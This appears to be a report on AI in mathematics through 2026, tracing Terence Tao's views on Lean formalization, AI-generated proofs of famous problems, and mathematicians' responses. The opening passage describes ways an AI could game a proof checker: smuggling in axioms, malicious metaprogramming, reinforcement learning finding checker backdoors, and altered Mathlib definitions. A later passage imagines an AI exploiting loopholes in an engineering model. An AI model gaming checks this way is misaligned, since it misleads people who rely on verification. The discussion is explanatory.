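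One danger is that the proof adds axioms to the standard three, because Lean accepts axioms without proof. At the extreme, an AI could add the desired theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, so anyone who knows to look can easily detect this. A more technical danger is malicious metaprogramming, code that manipulates how Lean processes the file so that a false proof appears to pass. Tao also warned about subtle errors in formalizing the statement, especially if an AI did that too.

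None of this requires a dishonest user. Tao told Patel that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, is very good at finding backdoors in a checker. Klowden and Tao also mention a theoretical attack in which someone subtly alters a key definition in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. Every later proof that used the definition might then pass but mean something different from what its readers believed.

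Formal verification also does not show whether a result is interesting or why it is true. Klowden and Tao call proofs "odorless" when they pass verification but offer little insight.

Formalization was meanwhile becoming less work. In 2024, Tao had estimated that a formal proof was about 20 times as hard to write as an ordinary one. By March 2026, he and Klowden estimated that formalizing a proof took five to ten times as long as writing the original. Three months later, that estimate was out of date for some work. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026) reports his post of 21 June about a project to put numerical estimates from number theory into Lean. AI was completing almost every formalization task within hours of his issuing it. Only weeks before, volunteers who knew both Lean and number theory had taken weeks to claim and finish such tasks.

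### When ideas are nearly free

In the Patel interview, Tao said that AI had made generating ideas almost effortless, much as the internet had done for communication. People could now produce thousands of theories about one scientific problem, and the bottleneck was now checking and evaluating them. Many journals were already reporting a flood of AI-generated submissions. He said that scientists can reach a consensus on one paper in a few years, but that this process cannot handle a thousand papers a day.

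If an attempt costs almost nothing, *c* drops out of the formula for cost per success, (*c* + *k*)/*p*, leaving *k*/*p*, the cost of a check divided by the success rate. At a success rate of 2%, each correct result requires 50 checks on average. Cheaper AI does not reduce the cost of those checks unless it also raises the success rate or makes checking cheaper.

Tao's historical example was Johannes Kepler, who first believed that the spacing of the six known planets matched the five Platonic solids. The theory was beautiful, but it was off by about 10% when Kepler compared it with Tycho Brahe's observations, which were ten times more precise than any earlier ones. Tao thought Brahe deserved to be celebrated alongside Kepler for providing the data that exposed the error. A weaker check can let a false idea survive for a long time. The astronomer Johann Bode later fitted a formula to the planets'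 distances, and the discoveries of Uranus and Ceres both agreed with it. But Neptune, discovered later, was far from the predicted distance.

First Proof's first batch had the same bottleneck. According to OpenAI's transcript, AI users generated many proofs, some terrible and some quite good, and there was no effective way to judge how novel or interesting each one was. In response, the second batch used thirty referees, which was labor-intensive. Lean can relieve the bottleneck when the goal is a definite theorem, but it cannot help assess the merit of a proposed definition, a new conjecture or a research strategy. An AI might generate a hundred of those for one human expert to assess.

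Checking can also go wrong when AI tools read one another's results, as Tao discovered on the Erdős problems site. AI search tools had found solutions to supposedly open problems in obscure papers, so he helped launch an effort to search the literature on each problem systematically. Contributors posted what the tools found, including when they found nothing. These reports were useful to human readers, but later AI searches also found them and treated them as authoritative, so a search that missed a paper could make the next one more likely to miss it too.

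Klowden and Tao compare this to "citogenesis", the cartoonist Randall Munroe's joke name for circular citation. The word "open" on the site could similarly affect attempts to solve a problem. A speaker at the OpenAI event said that a model asked to try an Erdős problem would first look it up, find that it was open and conclude that it was too hard. Users got better results by telling the model to stay off the internet and that the problem was easy.

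## When correct proofs became plentiful, July to December 2026

### Judgments that events overtook

In January 2026 Tao put AI's success rate on Erdős problems at one or two percent and saw no sign that the median problem was within reach. In March he and Klowden wrote that deep conjectures were beyond fully autonomous AI.

The March judgment began to look doubtful in July, when Anthropic's model Fable, working alone, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was about when polynomials can reverse a transformation defined by other polynomials. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Tao as saying it was "highly unlikely" that brute force had found the example.

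De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recount in *After Math* that on 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow. The problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", that is, stop being smooth after a finite time. Guillen (2026) explains in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that OpenAI's internal model found a blow-up with forcing, in which an outside force also acts on the fluid. The official version of the problem allows such a force.

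In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem in Tao's own field of harmonic analysis about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) dates the proof to 18 October and its Lean version to the next day. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room it takes to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

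Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis is that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some that are easy to find, all lie on one line. It implies a limit on how irregular the primes can be, because the number of primes up to *x* would differ from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √*x* · log *x*. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

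djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record for a whole year was four. Because the ranking does not depend on what AI can solve, the count avoids some of the selection that Tao had complained about, though it leaves out how many attempts the solutions took and what they cost.

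The March judgment no longer held by the end of autumn. OpenAI obtained most of its October results with a single prompt each, though the Riemann proof is only partial evidence against the judgment because Alpöge guided Claude for months. The January judgment is harder to assess. Bloom's database still had 652 open problems in September, and OpenAI's October model made progress on fewer than one in ten of the problems it tried, so the median problem on that list was still out of reach. But by then AI was solving problems far more famous than the median Erdős problem, and it was no longer reasonable to say there was "no sign" that the rest would follow.

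Critics such as Szegedy had long said that Tao underrated how fast AI was improving, and these results support them. In Tao's defence, he was describing the tools of the day, and in 2023 he had forecast a trustworthy AI co-author by about 2026. Others also misjudged the pace. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of AI, as noting that only a week before the Riemann proof appeared, forecasters had expected one in 2035. Still, anyone who had based plans in March on what AI could not do would have been wrong by September. In *Why One of the World’s Greatest Mathematicians Is on a ‘War Footing’*, Tao told Bumiller (2026) that he had become "numb" to events that would have been jaw-dropping a year earlier.

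### Solving problems as a proxy

In his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao asked his audience to assume, as a premise rather than a forecast, that AI would soon manage a reasonable fraction of research tasks at a reasonable cost. He then asked them to consider what mathematicians want from research.

Mathematicians want to solve open problems, but they also want to develop theories, understand the world, train students and sustain a community. In the past, progress on one of these goals usually helped the others. Whoever solved a hard problem often had to invent a new technique. Other mathematicians took it up, students learned it, and it ended up in textbooks. Mathematicians could therefore treat solved problems as a proxy for progress on their other goals.

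Tao argued that AI threatens this arrangement, quoting the popular form of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He said that generative AI optimizes for answers that look satisfactory, so it is unusually good at meeting a measure without achieving what the measure is supposed to track. He added that AI companies have a financial incentive to produce achievements they can cite, such as solving a famous problem.

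### From solution to textbook

To show what the proxy had covered, Tao started with a crude goal, solving as many open problems as possible, and repaired it each time it failed. On its own, this goal encourages wrong solutions, and mathematicians with public email addresses were already used to a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. So people must also verify the solutions, which Lean and AI together were making much easier.

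A proof can be verified without anyone understanding it. By that summer, sites such as the Erdős problems database held dozens of AI-generated submissions. Many were probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to vouch for them, and several submitters said they were not qualified to do so themselves. Tao therefore added a third stage, explanation. He found the grammar of AI proofs nearly flawless, but they often covered trivial points at length and the most interesting part too briefly.

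He also thought a proof could be too well polished. Readers can learn from an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma where the author struggled and where they should slow down. Tao showed a page from a 1991 paper by the mathematician Jean Bourgain, covered in his own notes from when he was young and very frustrated. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he eventually sought them out.

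The fourth stage is acceptance, when other mathematicians absorb a result and use it in their own work. Authors can help by describing their false starts, but they cannot complete this stage themselves, however good their tools. In the fifth stage, the result enters textbooks. Mathematicians restate it in its natural generality, replace the first proof with the right one and connect it to neighbouring results. Tao considers this stage the slowest and the most valuable. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, he told the Congress that engineers and physicists want textbooks and will not search through the latest journal papers. AI developers need textbooks too, because their models learn from them.

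If AI speeds up only solving and verifying, proofs pile up waiting for the later stages, such as acceptance and inclusion in textbooks. Tao called this "proof indigestion" and described the wider change as a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance. In First Proof's second batch, 30 referees spent two days on 39 solutions to short problems, or about 1.5 expert-days per solution. At that rate, judging alone would take about 1,100 expert-days for the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, or nearly five working years for one person.

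As a rule of thumb for publication, Tao proposed that authors should be able to show convincingly that they could give a clear, correct and properly attributed expert-level talk on their result. He regards a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if Lean has verified it.

The Riemann proof is a hard test of this rule. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper, and that Tao regards it as an extreme case, a proof available only as Lean code. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke and that the real figure was 60,000. He had decided he could not produce anything readable anyway.

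The organizations behind Lean and Mathlib nevertheless declared "full confidence" in the proof a day after its release. The proof is also useful before anyone can explain it, because many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis and now hold without that assumption. Tao's rule therefore works better as a standard for publication and credit than as a test of whether other mathematicians may rely on a result.

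Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft, a human attempt, appeared on the same day. It was much closer to something an expert could present, but within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Tao had recommended in 2025 that AI be used this way, to find flaws in human work.

### The September declaration

In September Tao warned that AI could use up fruitful open problems. These problems are valuable partly because they stay unsolved for so long. Students can practise on them, and experts have to invent techniques to solve them. Once an answer is public, fewer people have a reason to work on the problem, and if nobody can learn from the solution, the techniques may never appear. In *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) contrasts Tao's tone that month with the optimism of his 2024 interview with Wong.

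On 11 September, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration he had signed with 24 other Fields Medallists. They accepted that LLMs could now solve major problems in many fields. But they wrote that AI companies' push to use such problems "as a benchmark" was harming mathematics, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground". They also complained that companies rushed to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly or cite earlier work, which raised questions of plagiarism.

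Credit was already in dispute. The day before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Buckmaster announced a blow-up result with Alpöge for the related Euler equations. Guillen reports that Buckmaster also accused OpenAI of misconduct.

Loh (2026) reports in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* that more than 7,000 people had signed the declaration by about 19 September. Loh also describes objections from economists. Tyler Cowen disagreed with the mathematicians but rejected the most cynical readings of their motives, and Joshua Gans called the episode "a loss of control from incumbents in a scientific field". Gans has a point about the 25 medallists who signed first, since they all won the highest honours under the old system. But that does not answer their argument about students, who have the most to lose if the problems they would have trained on are gone.

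The declaration contained no specific demands. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) made some on 29 September in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), after more than 600 mathematicians had answered its survey. The group asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use, and set out how companies should release any significant results they did produce.

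### OpenAI's October manuscripts

A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. One was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had considered such a result "complete science fiction".

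OpenAI disclosed the figure that Tao most often found missing, the number of problems tried. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) puts it at about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each. Counting partial progress, OpenAI succeeded on 372 of them, or about 9.3%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, so the rate for full solutions was about 5.9%. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%.

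The cost is less clear. Leech and colleagues report that each result took an average of "3 hours" of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Treating that as the price of a solution would be the mistake Tao warned about in 2025, because it leaves out the failed attempts. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost that much, a full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000. Even this range is uncertain, because the failed attempts may have used more or less computing than the successful ones.

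OpenAI released the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. The model was unreleased, so outsiders could not try it on the other problems. They could check the proofs, but only some of them by computer. The Xena Project, in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), found that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable code. Leech and colleagues put the share at 42% and added that, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

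OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for research at this level. These numbers are small for a release of 722 manuscripts, but they count only the errors people found in the first few days.

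Opinions of the writing varied widely. Roman Sauer called the solutions to two very different problems "deeply creative" and recognized one of his favourite techniques in them. But Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a senior colleague had found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted her account on Mastodon. Both experiences are consistent with Tao's complaint that explaining a proof is a separate achievement from getting it right.

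The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," AHM (2026) wrote. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson mocked that sentence by imagining the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested his identities. But in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) also wanted to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, because people who understood the new ideas could use them elsewhere.

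According to AHM, OpenAI defended its legitimacy by pointing to the Advisory Group, although the group had begun its recommendations by asking companies to stop such tests. OpenAI continued the tests, and on 26 October it published the local smoothing proof with its Lean version. Alpöge, at Anthropic, defended releasing only Lean code, saying it would be "obviously inappropriate" to post a massive, unreadable paper.

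### Math 2.0

Three days after OpenAI's release, Tao gave a public lecture at Caltech called "Math 2.0". He had planned it for May under the title "Machine Assisted Proof", but he changed it considerably because of recent events (Tao, 2026, *Math 2.0*). By then he accepted that people with enough computing power and access to the best models could solve many problems once thought difficult, increasingly without expertise of their own.

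Tao also corrected the headlines in his slides, noting that most problems at the frontier remained unsolved "even with massive computational expenditure". OpenAI's figures are consistent with this, since its model reported no progress on about 91% of the problems it tried. In December, 68 of djbinder's top 100 were still open, but if AI kept resolving them at the rate of the previous six months, fewer than half would remain by the end of March 2027. Tao's more lasting point is that mathematics has infinitely many problems, with no limit on their difficulty, so new ones will replace those that AI solves.

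Tao uses "Math 2.0" to mean a way of working in which AI supports human understanding as well as producing answers. At Harvard in November, he described applying one method to a thousand problems to see where it works, as a medical trial gives one drug to a thousand people. According to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*, he joked that at present "you need a thousand grad students for that." OpenAI's run on 4,000 problems could have provided similar data, but its ten published summaries are far too few. Tao added that AI still could not write a good textbook, which leaves the last of his five stages to people.

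Tao extended the argument beyond mathematics in a talk at UCLA on 16 October. In pure mathematics, Lean can check that a proof establishes the stated theorem. Engineers, however, work with a model of the world, and a solution can satisfy the model but fail in practice. Tao named power grids, air traffic control, drug development and chip design as examples, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给AI，危险可能很快到来* (2026). An AI might also exploit a loophole in the model, meeting every formal target while missing what people wanted.

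Suppose, in an example that is not Tao's, that engineers ask an AI for the cheapest way to run a power grid, and their model limits one power line to 100 megawatts. The AI loads the line to 99 and proves that no cheaper plan meets the limits. The proof is correct, but the model omits that the line can safely carry only 90 megawatts on a very hot day, so the plan would then overload it by 10%. Engineers who had worked out the plan themselves might have noticed the omission, and Tao fears that people will lose this safeguard as they delegate more of their thinking.

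In a *Nature* article on 22 October, he called on mathematicians to reconsider their goals now that AI produces proofs faster than people can absorb them. He argued that AI could strengthen human understanding if research methods and incentives changed.

His warning about the physical world applies more to some fields than others. Drug developers run clinical trials and chipmakers test their products, so a flawed design has to pass another check before it reaches the public. Operators of a power grid or an air traffic system can test a plan in simulation, but if the simulation leaves out the same thing the model did, they may not discover the error until the plan is in use.
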